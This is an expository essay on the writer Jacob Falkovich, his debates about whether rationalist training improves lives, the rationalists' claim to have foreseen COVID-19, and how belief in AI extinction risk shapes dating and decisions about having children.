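# Jacob Falkovich on the rationalist community and AI risk

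## Falkovich and the rationalist community

Jacob Falkovich is a Russian-Israeli writer who settled in New York and became known for Putanumonit, a blog about reasoning, numbers and love. He belongs to the rationalist community, the people and local meetups that grew up around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Many in that community believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and some have devoted their careers to preventing it. Falkovich has written about the community for about a decade. He credits its ideas with improving his life but has also described how its members' habits of thought can go wrong.

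Falkovich's remarks on AI are mostly asides in writing on other subjects, so it is often necessary to distinguish what he says about AI from what his views on reasoning imply about it. The most important texts are *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019); *The Treacherous Path to Rationality* (2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic; and *Coupling for Decouplers*, a set of dating essays that he reposted on LessWrong. Other sources include his shorter pieces on the pandemic and the brain, comments, and interviews.

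### His career as a writer

In *Users Manual*, his blog's page for new readers, Falkovich writes as Jacob and describes a family of academics, a detour into business school and an amateur's love of data science. He also promises a small payment to anyone who clearly explains a serious error of his. He moved from Israel to the United States in 2011 to study, and discovered LessWrong a couple of years later. He told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg (2021), in *Rationality Education and Dating*, that the first piece that changed anything for him was Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer". Until then, people had kept drawing him into debates about Israel. Reading it, he realized that he had been thinking about the conflict as an advocate and had never really tried to find out what was true.

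The Putanumonit archive begins in October 2015. Falkovich has filed 29 of its posts under "rationality" and 25 under "love", compared with two each under "alignment" and "artificial intelligence". He reposts many of his essays on LessWrong and writes in his profile there that he helps run the New York meetup.

The dating posts drew so many questions and stories from readers that Falkovich had material for a book. He wrote a proposal, scrapped it, and instead launched the weekly newsletter *Second Person* at the turn of 2025. On 27 August 2025 he announced "One Last Month of Second Person" (Falkovich 2025), whose subtitle mentions a new job and a book in progress. But the newsletter directory Reletter lists a later issue, on schooling, from around February 2026, and three new posts appeared on Putanumonit in May and June 2026.

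### How a community about clear thinking came to AI

*Rat Traps*, an essay in Asterisk on rationalist writing, traces the genre to the comments of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment. Yudkowsky, a leading contributor to the blog, spun off LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for "applied rationality". Its founding texts were the Sequences, several hundred short essays on probability, evidence, language and self-deception, most of which he had already written for Overcoming Bias.

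Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. By the time he wrote the Sequences, he had already concluded that a machine much smarter than people would probably be a disaster unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. He had trouble getting this across. Readers had to reason about an unprecedented event, avoid picturing the machine as a clever human with human motives, and keep going when the conclusion sounded like science fiction. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly to teach those habits, though most of the essays are about reasoning in general, and many readers came only for that.

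*AI risk* here means the danger that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. *AI alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI timelines* are a person's estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability. *The Problem*, a short statement of the case for alarm, is based on the claim that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, so systems as general as a person would probably lead quickly to systems far beyond any person. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number and later put the threat above 50%.

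The community thus acquired two purposes. One was to train people to reason better about anything, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took up through its workshops. The other was to find people to work on AI risk, at MIRI and elsewhere. The same individuals and donors often served both, but training succeeds if it improves someone's beliefs and decisions on any subject, while recruitment succeeds if able people take up one particular problem. Combining the two also carries a hazard, since a teacher who expects good reasoning to lead to a particular conclusion may come to judge students by whether they reach it.

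Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and is probably the community's best-known author after Yudkowsky, has described how the two purposes separated. In a post about the writer Julia Galef, Alexander (2021) recalled that most of the early members left around 2012 to do other things. Some went into AI "to try to save the world", others into effective altruism (the movement to make charity do as much good as possible), and Alexander into blogging. A few stayed with the original project. Falkovich, who discovered LessWrong at about this time, took up that project as a writer.

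By then its content was changing. The early material dealt with what he calls "bad math" biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging whether one has found an example of it. Later writers looked for the causes of bias in social life. Falkovich told Greenberg that *The Elephant in the Brain*, by the economist Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler, gets at what should be the heart of rationality, which is that most thinking helps people fit in with a group, show loyalty to it and signal the right values. On this view, teaching people about biases may do harm, because a person who thinks politically will use the lesson to spot biases in political enemies.

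### The defence of self-improvement

Falkovich published *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* on 8 December 2019. It opens with a parable in which everyone on Earth forgets that basketball skill can be trained. Scholars explain why some people shoot better than others by citing genes, incentives and human nature. A Nobel laureate catalogues the biases in people's jump shots and reports that his own shot did not improve. Then a woman who just wants to play better reads the research, changes her technique and practises. Others join her and call themselves Basketballists. Passers-by jeer that none of them hits every shot, and the Basketballists have trouble proving that the training works because the gains are small compared with the differences between players.

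The laureate represents Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose research on bias supplied much of the Sequences' early material. In an interview with the writer Sam Harris, Kahneman discussed many biases and held out almost no hope of correcting any of them. Falkovich answers that Kahneman has mostly described irrationality to psychology students and, as far as Falkovich knows, has put less effort than CFAR into building a community and a curriculum to reduce it.

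Alexander was the harder opponent because he knew the community from within. In his 2009 essay *Extreme Rationality*, he had argued that success depends on so many things, from height to hairstyle, that advanced rationality might matter no more than good fashion sense. He guessed that its correlation with success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. When Falkovich told him that LessWrong had greatly improved his finances, friendships and love life, Alexander replied that the improvements came from Falkovich's intelligence and motivation, which would have produced the same result if he had put them into some other philosophy.

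Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success, and cryptocurrency is the test case. LessWrong first discussed Bitcoin in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. In a later survey of Slate Star Codex readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C for this and himself an F, while Falkovich gave both the community and himself an A. Falkovich points out that two thirds of these 1,289 readers were under 30, many were students or had no money to risk, and most had arrived after the early discussions, so perhaps not many more than 15% could have profited at all. He estimates that at most 1% of Americans in general made $1,000 from cryptocurrency.

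That comparison makes the rationalists look somewhat better than it should, since young people in technical jobs were more likely than the average American to buy Bitcoin regardless of what they read. It would be fairer to compare them with programmers of the same age. The essay mentions the community's AI work only in this passage, where Falkovich gives the rationalists credit for the Bitcoin gains that funded MIRI and CFAR for years ahead but does not argue that MIRI was right about AI.

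Alexander's main explanation for the missing benefits was akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided to do, since a better decision doesn't help someone who lacks the will to carry it out. Falkovich thinks akrasia has its effect earlier. People read LessWrong for fun, and akrasia keeps them from ever trying to change how they think. Only 7% of LessWrong survey respondents had attended a CFAR workshop, and only 20% had ever written a post. His explanation is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because anyone who fails to improve can be said not to have tried.

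His best argument is statistical. Taking the survey data on income, he raised the income of every rationalist by 25% and charted the result beside the original. The two charts look the same. The correlation between being a rationalist and income moved from −0.01 to 0.02, and he reckons that a correlation of 0.1 would require tripling every rationalist's income. The reason lies in how a correlation with a yes-or-no trait works:

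r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average incomes of rationalists and of everyone else, s is the standard deviation of all incomes, and p is the share of rationalists. With p at about a quarter, the square root is 0.43, so a correlation of 0.1 requires a gap of roughly 0.23 standard deviations. A few very high earners raise s to several times the average income, so that gap is a lot of money, and Alexander's "closer to 0.1" would describe an enormous benefit.

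The exercise shows that a 25% gain could exist without anyone noticing it in the survey, but the survey gives no evidence that there is such a gain.

Falkovich expects such a gain to come slowly, at about 3% a year. Eight years at that rate give 27%, and someone who starts at 18 would be three times better off by 55. The threefold figure assumes that the improvements continue for 37 years and build on one another, which he supports with an analogy to compound interest but no data. He adds that the returns are uneven, because a slight edge can matter hugely when a rare opportunity arrives. His examples are Bitcoin and meeting his wife. His guesses about the next opportunity are a technology start-up, a political upheaval and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and he does not mention AI by name. In a later LessWrong comment, he applied the idea to danger, writing that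 he measures his own rationality by asking what he would have done as a rich Jew in Vienna in 1936.

### The replies

Alexander answered at length in the comments. He had written his 2009 essay against people who expected rationalists to become billionaires with little effort or unify physics in a couple of years, and he objected much less to a claim of 10%. But he thought the basketball parable exposed a weakness in the argument. Basketball players get better by shooting baskets, and salesmen by making sales. Alexander doubted that examining one's mental blocks in a workshop was worth more than another hour spent practicing the skill itself.

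He also argued by analogy to efficient markets. People have wanted money, status and love for thousands of years, and evolution shaped the brain to pursue them, so any technique that one small community could discover by thinking for a while should have been found long ago. He expected rationality to help most where instinct gives no guidance and few people have looked, as in philosophy or charity. He worried that self-help might harm the community, since a field that promises sex or money attracts charlatans and is too noisy for anyone to check their intuitions.

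Falkovich accepted the argument for starting companies but rejected it for happiness. He wrote that hardly anyone profits from helping another person build a good relationship, and that dating apps earn more when their users stay single. Alexander replied that advice is also a market, and that anyone with a method that worked could get rich selling it. Another commenter doubted this because a guru loses customers once they recover.

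Another objection to the market argument drew on trigger-action plans, in which a person decides in advance that when one thing happens they will do another. These plans are very simple and seem to work well, yet psychologists clearly formulated the idea only in 1999. If something so easy went unused for so long, other easy things may be unused too. Alexander allowed that this might be a case where he was wrong.

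The two men disagreed partly about words. Alexander agreed that the community had improved his life, through better friends and sound advice such as "invest in index funds", but he had not counted that as rationalist self-improvement. Falkovich meant a more general ability to ask whether something is true where others ask whether it is acceptable. He illustrated the difference with friends in New York who were similar to his rationalist friends in age, class and intelligence, but who picked stocks by intuition, stayed in jobs they hated and could not think systematically about dating. This is thin evidence, since he chose the friends and judged the outcomes himself.

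A later reviewer on LessWrong liked the parable but drew a less comfortable lesson from it, that rationality had not yet had its Fosbury Flop, though it might get one within a few years. Dick Fosbury won Olympic gold in the high jump in 1968 by going over the bar backwards, and the rest of the sport soon copied him.

Falkovich revised *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* thirteen months after publishing it. He now defined his subject as better beliefs leading to better lives, distinguishing it from workshop techniques that he considered close to therapy, and added a reply to the market argument. He also acknowledged a problem that the original had mostly passed over. LessWrong readers score far above average on intelligence tests and tend to come from analytical fields, so their successes are weak evidence of what rationality would do for most people. He had already reached the same view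 in *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, where he argued that rationality works mainly for those who seek it out and that teaching it more widely will bring limited benefits.

Falkovich does not apply this conclusion to AI, but it affects the community's two purposes unequally. The Sequences can recruit for AI risk just by reaching enough people who already lean towards that way of thinking, but training the public to reason requires changing people who do not.

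## Explicit reason, COVID-19 and the claim to be heard on AI

Falkovich's doubts about teaching rationality to everyone date from the year he thought it had won its greatest public victory. In *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, he wrote that rationalists had got nearly everything about COVID-19 right, months before most officials, journalists and experts. He tried to explain how they did it and why so few people would want to copy them. This explanation is also the closest he comes to arguing that people should take the community's other warnings seriously.

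### Three ways of thinking

Falkovich calls the method that succeeded *explicit reason*. It involves thinking slowly and deliberately, gathering data in a real effort to find out what is true, doing the arithmetic with some understanding of the mathematics, building models whose predictions could turn out wrong, and watching for known biases.

People mostly rely on two easier alternatives to explicit reason. *Intuition* gives quick answers that a person cannot explain, as in catching a ball or sensing someone's mood. *Social cognition*, Falkovich's name for the group-minded thinking described in *The Elephant in the Brain*, helps people fit in or gain status. It can overrule intuition, as when people in conformity experiments go along with the group about the length of a line. People often don't notice it happening, so a belief they adopted to please a group feels true to them.

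Falkovich's example is an article of 28 February 2020 by Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*. By his account, Sunstein told readers that people neglect probabilities and that they therefore feared the virus more than they had reason to. Sunstein described experiments with electric shocks and gambles but did not work out any probabilities for COVID-19. Falkovich concludes that social cognition had misled an expert on the failures of intuition, because preparing for a pandemic was then seen as a mark of low-status reactionaries and progressive academics were supposed to mock it.

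It is fair to criticize the missing calculation, but the motive offered for it is a guess. Someone can underrate a new virus by reasoning badly, and it is easy to accuse an opponent of social cognition whenever his friends share his views.

### The community as a training hall

Beginners at explicit reason have a hard time because intuition and social cognition usually serve people well. Most problems that people want to solve, such as making friends or losing weight, can't be solved by deliberate thought alone, so the first attempts tend to fail. Beginners also get sneered at, because working something out for oneself implies that everyone who didn't bother was foolish. Falkovich thinks the loudest mockery comes from people who tried and gave up. When Yudkowsky experimented with an odd diet based on a new theory of metabolism, veterans of other diets scoffed at his hubris without finding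 a flaw in the theory.

Falkovich believes the main purpose of LessWrong and its meetups is to protect people at this stage. He compares the community to a martial arts dojo. Outsiders see awkward people who undervalue tact, tradition and intuition, and he concedes they are partly right. But the lopsided norms make members practise the one skill that other places discourage. Greenberg compares this to a jiu-jitsu class, where students may not punch even though punching is useful in a fight. Falkovich agrees, and says many older members later go back to what the training left out, such as meditation and the emotions.

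The rationalist community has its own ranks and beliefs. Wealth, looks and credentials count for little, and arguing with Yudkowsky in public earns more respect than citing him. Falkovich mentions AI as one of the things that frighten newcomers. He says that a sentence combining "AI may kill all humans in the next decade" with the hope of living forever would drive most people away. One young woman he knew left over much milder ideas. He treats the belief about AI as an obstacle for newcomers and doesn't argue for or against it.

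The rationalist community also rewards members for admitting mistakes. In mid-March 2020, Falkovich gave friends his worst case for New York in early April, which proved too low by a factor of five. He announced the error on Facebook. He told Greenberg that most of the credit for this belonged to his rationalist friends, who made up half his audience there and praised him for the admission. He said that admitting error is extremely hard without such rewards. On this account, members still rely on social cognition, but the community changes what they get approval for.

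### Permission to worry

Falkovich's own claim to have seen the pandemic coming rests on *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which he wrote in four hours. It contains little epidemiology. He tells readers that the worst thing that could happen to them is being seen preparing before they have permission, and he gives them that permission. He advises them to stock up on food, soap and medicine and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home.

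The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did not report the smoke even when it made them cough. If three students had each acted independently at the solo rate, the chance of none responding would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%.

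Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. He thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that there will never be such an alarm for advanced AI because the evidence will stay open to dispute until very late. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an agreed signal before working on AI alignment will wait too long.

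In *Seeing the Smoke*, Falkovich applied the same experiment to COVID-19, a danger that would become obvious within weeks, and offered to be the first person to get up. He did not mention AI, but a reader, Sammy Martin, made the connection in a comment on the LessWrong copy. Martin called the outbreak partly a test run for an existential risk and could imagine facing a similar one-in-five chance of a dangerously fast AI takeoff.

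Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, doubts the story about alarms. Darley and Latané preferred a different explanation, that people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Two calm companions are also some evidence that nothing is wrong. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even while an alarm was ringing. Grace expects concern about AI to spread through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people brave enough to accept the embarrassment of speaking early.

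That is close to what Falkovich was doing, but the psychologists' explanation also shows a limit of his method. Permission will get people out of their seats if embarrassment is what keeps them there. But if they take their neighbours' calm as a sign of safety, they need to be shown that the danger is real, and Falkovich had declined to give further factual reasons.

Falkovich had been slow to respond himself. He told Greenberg that a friend who lived alone and was "not very socially popular" had warned him on 10 February and was buying food and ammunition. Falkovich wrote his post on 26 February and blamed the delay on being more social and more sensitive to other people's opinions. But *Seeing the Smoke* describes him selling 10% of his shares and buying respirators and beans after reading a tweet of 17 February. He seems to have acted on the danger before he was willing to talk about it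 in public.

### Were the rationalists early?

Put together, Falkovich's remarks make an argument with four steps:

1. Explicit reason does better than intuition and social cognition when a problem is new and complex, data are plentiful and trustworthy analysis is scarce.
2. COVID-19 was such a problem.
3. Rationalists applied explicit reason to it and saw the danger early.
4. People should therefore be readier to listen when rationalists warn about something else.

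Falkovich never says outright that rationalists should be heard on AI, though he states the rest of the argument explicitly. He hopes people will become slightly more willing to hear out "the next nerd", and he closes by telling anyone who found COVID-19 frightening and badly handled, "boy, have we got some more things to tell you." AI is the obvious candidate, since he named it earlier in the essay, but this is an inference. He similarly told Greenberg that the next time rationalists disagree with the world, people might remember who was right about cryptocurrency and COVID-19, again without naming AI.

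The historical claim is the easiest to check, and a writer called Yarrow did so in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, calling the community's account of itself a myth. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm also gave an early warning, writing in the New York Times that the virus seemed to spread through the air and that people without symptoms could pass it on (quoted in CIDRAP, 2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
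|---|---|
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
| 10 February | Santa Clara County declares a health emergency; Falkovich's friend warns him |
| 24 February | Osterholm's article appears |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) warns of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises stockpiling; Falkovich writes *Seeing the Smoke* |
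| 28 February | The essay appears on LessWrong |

A LessWrong reviewer, DirectedEvolution, went through the New York Times for that February and reached a milder version of the same verdict. The Times ran 85 articles on the virus in the first week. The reviewer thought two of them mattered, and even the one that predicted a pandemic was a jumble of conflicting quotations. By the last week the coverage was openly alarmed, and Falkovich's essay roughly matched it. DirectedEvolution thought the essay's value lay in telling members of the community what they ought to do. The reviewer was more impressed by the share sale, which came before most of the market's eventual 32% fall.

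Yarrow's dates do not settle all of Falkovich's claims. Falkovich says that rationalists began raising the alarm privately in January, which a search of LessWrong posts cannot confirm or refute, and at least one worried post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 January. He also credits them with better judgement in March, when the CDC was telling people not to wear masks. That claim is about the quality of their advice, so a timeline of when they raised the alarm is barely relevant to it. But the dates do show that rationalists were not months ahead of experts. Some rationalists prepared a few weeks before most other people did, when leading specialists were already predicting a pandemic in a national newspaper.

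Trustworthy analysis was also less scarce than Falkovich's argument requires. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine, said in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. He then complained that he had watched people rediscover standard problems in estimating death rates that were in most textbooks, and that the movement's discussions looked worse the more a listener knew about epidemiology. Yarrow quotes both remarks. They concern effective altruists, who overlap with the rationalists but are a distinct group.

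The best-known evidence on the other side is a March 2021 tweet in which Dominic Cummings, who had been Boris Johnson's chief adviser, thanked Falkovich for *Seeing the Smoke*. In the tweet, which Falkovich and Speyer reproduce in *Monastery and Throne*, Cummings credited the essay and a post by Scott Alexander with helping people in Downing Street "realize we were going terribly wrong." The two posts were not independent, since Alexander's *Coronavirus* (2020) sent readers to *Seeing the Smoke* for the reasons to prepare. Yarrow doubts the story because 229 scientists still felt they had to demand tougher measures in mid-March 2020. Another commenter observed that Cummings read rationalist blogs and probably did not read survivalist forums, so the episode is better evidence of who had access to him than of who was right first.

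In *Changing British Minds* (2021), Falkovich writes that he still cannot tell whether the British lockdown was a good decision. He spent much of March reading about hydroxychloroquine, which turned out to be mostly a waste of time, and in December he underestimated how much vaccines would help.

Falkovich's level of worry followed the COVID-19 case numbers in both directions, and this deserves more weight than he gives it. Someone who is always alarmed will be early to every real disaster, so an early warning proves little unless the same person can also relax when the danger falls. In June 2020, Falkovich calculated that small gatherings in New York had become safe and said so, and people who had admired him in February called him irresponsible.

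### From a pandemic to AI

Case numbers are what the two dangers do not share. In February 2020, anyone could take the number of infections outside China, estimate how fast it was doubling and project it forward, and within weeks events would show whether the projection was any good. Alexander and two other LessWrong users made forecasts about the pandemic that April, and Alexander scored them in *Mantic Monday*, mostly against how things stood at the end of the year. He used a logarithmic rule that gives no points for answering 50%. A simple version awards

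log(2p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, someone who is 90% confident gains 0.59 points if right and loses 1.61 if wrong, so overconfidence quickly shows.

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one, and a forecast that names no date isn't refuted when another year passes safely. Predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to test. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got only two tentative answers. But someone could predict AI's capabilities very well and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would turn against people.

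Yudkowsky's essay makes the analogy harder to use. He thinks that hardly anyone can predict the timing of a major invention, because the signs look much the same from the outside two years ahead as they do decades ahead. If so, skill at projecting a curve is of limited use. A willingness to act while the evidence is still disputed might carry over from COVID-19, but it helps only if the danger is real. So the case for AI risk has to rest mostly on arguments about AI. Rationalists are not the only people worried. In a large survey of machine learning researchers that Grace helped run, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

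Social cognition may also work in the other direction. A reader of *Seeing the Smoke* pointed out that the mathematics was no harder than schoolwork, and suggested that the community's real contribution was fellow dissenters. In conformity experiments, one ally is often enough to make a person break with the majority. This would explain how rationalists could take a pandemic seriously while their neighbours laughed, and also how they could go on believing in an AI catastrophe if the arguments for it were weak, since a member whose friends are worried needs courage to disagree with them.

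Most of the material for this objection comes from Falkovich himself. He guesses that he spends 97% of his time going along with social reality, compared with 99.9% for a typical person. He told Greenberg that many people he knows, including rationalists, exaggerate small risks in their own lives, and that explicit atheism serves the community as a tribal marker. He does not ask in any of these pieces whether fear of AI might be another such marker. A commenter came closer to that question during a LessWrong argument about AI timelines, saying that many people who expect advanced AI soon are repeating reasons that somebody else worked out and cannot discuss them in any depth. This was an impression from conversations, and it concerns how people came to hold the belief, which may still be true.

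### What happened when people listened

Falkovich wants rationalists to be heard but not to rule. After the Cummings tweet, he compared the community to a monastery whose members study the world and pass on what they notice. He advised anyone in power who wanted a rationalist adviser to hire one secretly and pay only for accurate, well-calibrated predictions. By then, people worried about AI had been seeking influence more directly for years.

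Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the rationalists were heard on AI and that this made matters worse by their own standards. Warning that a machine could be powerful enough to destroy humanity also advertises how powerful it could be. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held to spread such concerns, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2021, a group left OpenAI to start Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment that had come from the rationalists. Landau-Taylor says that he raised the danger of an arms race with two leading rationalists in 2013. He says both accepted that their campaign might speed up AI but gave him no reason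 to think that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

He expects the same result from lobbying governments. He predicts that a state convinced of AI's importance will develop it for military use. He also sees no point in delay, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and will handle the problem less well in ten years. He believes that rationality training failed, and that by about 2017 the movement had given up the idea that its members would govern AI better because they reasoned better. Falkovich was still defending the personal benefits of that training two years later, but his doubts about spreading it widely are consistent with this view.

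The replies on LessWrong focused on delay. Several people said that Landau-Taylor had mistaken its purpose, which is to give researchers time to work out how to align AI, and that technical knowledge accumulates even while governments decline. One participant accepted this but was pessimistic about solving the problem in a hundred years. Others said that most policy groups want transparency, safety research and international agreements, which would be useful whether or not AI slows down. Landau-Taylor had also complained that nobody can say when superintelligence will arrive. A reader answered that it makes sense to build defences against asteroids without knowing when the next one will hit.

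The history was harder to dismiss, and some who disliked the article thought he had told it fairly well. He shows that the warnings helped bring investors and founders together, but not how much later the same technology would have arrived without the warnings. We would need to know that to judge whether they did more harm than good.

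## Distress, doom and ordinary life

The warnings about AI also affected the people who believed them. Falkovich has written about the distress that rationalist ideas can cause, but his main example is not about AI. His remedy suits that example better than it suits someone who expects the world to end.

### The woman who left

In *The Treacherous Path to Rationality*, Falkovich mentions AI to show how rationalists sound to newcomers, but he gives much more space to a young woman who left over milder ideas. She contacted him in June 2020 through a form for readers who wanted to meet him. He found her bright, scrupulously honest and keen to understand the world in order to improve it, and they talked for many hours. Three months later she told him that she didn't want to spend time with him or any other rationalist, because beliefs she had picked up from them were causing her serious distress.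 One of the two beliefs he describes was that people differ in intelligence in ways that adults can hardly change, and that this affects what they can achieve in some fields. The other was that people argue about politics mostly to signal to their own group.

Falkovich was sad and puzzled. He believes both things himself, and they have had little effect on his life beyond keeping him out of advanced mathematics and political fights on Facebook. He still has a normal job, a wife, two guinea pigs and many friends outside the community. But the same beliefs could easily harm her more. Someone who already avoids politics loses little by deciding that it is mostly posturing, but she had politically progressive friends and hoped to make the world better.

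### The valley and the buckets

Rationalists had already noticed that some young people think and live worse soon after learning about biases, a period they call the *valley of bad rationality*. Falkovich believes that people enter it when they lose touch with intuition and social cognition and try to justify every decision with explicit reasoning. Some are overconfident after a few early successes, and others are angry about the dogma they have had to unlearn.

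He suspects that his friend had also made *bucket errors*, treating separate beliefs as one so that giving up one seems to require giving up the others. LessWrong's *Bucket Errors* gives the example of a child who dreams of becoming a writer and refuses to admit to a spelling mistake, because to the child that would mean failing to become a writer. Showing the child a dictionary therefore only makes matters worse.

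Falkovich guesses that the woman had tied her affection for her friends to the belief that their activism was rapidly improving the world. She may also have valued people in general because she thought anyone who worked hard could help save the planet. If talent is unequal and politics is mostly signalling, it would then seem to follow that her job was useless, most people were useless and her friends were evil. She could not accept any of that, so she backed away from the ideas and the people who held them.

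This is a guess about someone else's mind, and Falkovich does not report that she agreed. According to the CFAR handbook's chapter *Bucket Errors*, CFAR staff came up with the concept and it has no formal research behind it, although most of their alumni found that it rang true. It builds on the better-documented finding, associated with Kahneman, that people often answer an easier question in place of the one they were asked.

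### "It all adds up to normalcy"

To get out of the valley, Falkovich suggests starting with the kinds of thinking that served a person well before she discovered rationalism. She could look for explicit reasons to value her friends, but he warns that this often only moves the bucket errors elsewhere. People like their friends because it feels right and because everyone does it, and he sees no need for a journal citation to justify that. He wants people to use reason alongside intuition, social instinct and trusted authorities. If the average person uses explicit reason 1% of the time, he thinks a sensible goal is 3% or 5%, not 90%. He also tells readers that "it all adds up to normalcy in the end," so they shouldn't let the frightening ideas scare them.

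His evidence is that his own life is better than it was before he found LessWrong. A LessWrong reviewer who liked the essay was less sure that everyone gets through the valley. The reviewer wrote that people in it can try to go back or press on, and that either may fail.

The phrase about normalcy comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine*, where it reads "it all adds up to normality." Yudkowsky borrowed it for his essays on quantum physics. He meant that a correct theory, however strange, has to agree with what people have already observed. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space can still put a cup on it. The principle works well for the ideas that upset Falkovich's friend. If intelligence is hard to change, that was already true before she heard about it, and her friends are no worse than they were.

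Falkovich mentions AI among the frightening ideas and gives the same advice for all of them, but he does not discuss how a forecast differs from the rest. If AI is likely to kill everyone within ten years, the world is going to change, and it is little comfort that life has been normal so far.

Part of the advice still helps. A person who thinks catastrophe is likely may also believe that friendships no longer matter, or that any hour not spent trying to prevent it is a betrayal. Neither belief follows from the forecast, and she can drop both without changing her mind about AI. But someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance within ten years does have a good reason to save less for retirement and to think twice about a long degree. Those conclusions aren't bucket errors, because they do depend on the forecast.

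### The man at Lighthaven

AI timelines get in the way of ordinary life in one of Falkovich's later essays, the title essay of *Coupling for Decouplers*. It opens with a party at Lighthaven, the community's venue in Berkeley. A young man recognised a friend of Falkovich's from her "date-me doc", a public page where a single person describes themselves and the partner they want. She asked whether he had filled out the application. He said he hadn't, because he didn't think her family plans would work with his AI timelines.

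Falkovich tells this as a joke about rationalists and dating. He suggests that their age, the shortage of women, and a tendency to settle down late combined with fear of an imminent apocalypse may be enough to explain how many rationalists are single. He promises to return to the man eventually but does not in this essay, which goes on to argue that detached reasoning works badly in love. He never says whether the man's timelines were wrong or whether the man should have ignored them.

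The rest of the essay suggests a criticism of the man. Falkovich writes that a relationship changes what people want, and that nobody can love someone they see only through a checklist made before they met. The man had compared a document with a forecast and given up before finding out whether he liked her. Yet if he expected the world to end while any child they had was still small, he had a serious disagreement with a woman who wanted a family, and telling her at once was fairer than telling her two years later.

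### Whether to have children

Falkovich does not seem to have said publicly how people who expect an AI catastrophe should decide about having children. Other rationalists have argued about it at length on LessWrong. In one discussion, a person who had always wanted children asked whether it would be wrong to have them now, and whether the children's happiness would be false and meaningless if they died young.

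Several people replied, in effect, that this was a bucket error. One remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. A former CFAR employee who had since spent about four years at MIRI was among the community's most pessimistic forecasters and was having a child that year. This parent was almost offended on behalf of young children by the suggestion that their joy depended on hope.

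The same parent accepted that timing could matter. The first years of raising a child are exhausting, and someone who thinks disaster is quite likely within two years has a solid reason not to spend those two years pregnant or caring for an infant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, said he did not have a second child because his estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. He added that his timelines had since shortened further. He thought the decision to have a child depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the danger and whether a child would interfere with that work, as he believed it would with his. This argument is about how to use the time left, so it could hold even if a short childhood is well worth having.

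In *would you have a baby in 2024*, a mother expecting her second child recalls that she once assumed a baby would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first was born, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. *Raising children on the eve of AI* argues that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life, and reports that the author's older children are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes.

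These parents are doing roughly what Falkovich recommends, which is to weigh a strong attachment against a calculation. But their testimony is one-sided, because few parents would say they regret a child they love, and people who decided against having one cannot make the comparison. It also doesn't settle whether the choice is fair to the child. One opponent argued that although parents have always known a child might die young, nobody sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten.

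A man who mourned his lost future on LessWrong in 2025 found that reasoning did not help. He had looked at his only pair of winter boots and realised that he would probably never buy another. He thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone within 20 years, but saw some chance that it would give people billions of years of wonderful life. On average, his prospects were superb, since a 15% chance of living ten billion years is worth 1.5 billion years even if the other 85% is worth nothing. Yet he said he would be very scared to press a button that offered a 15% chance of utopia and a 60% chance of death, and he still wished he could raise a family in a world like this one. Falkovich expects explicit reason to unsettle people and ordinary attachments to steady them, but this man's reasoning gave him grounds for hope while his attachment to ordinary life distressed him.

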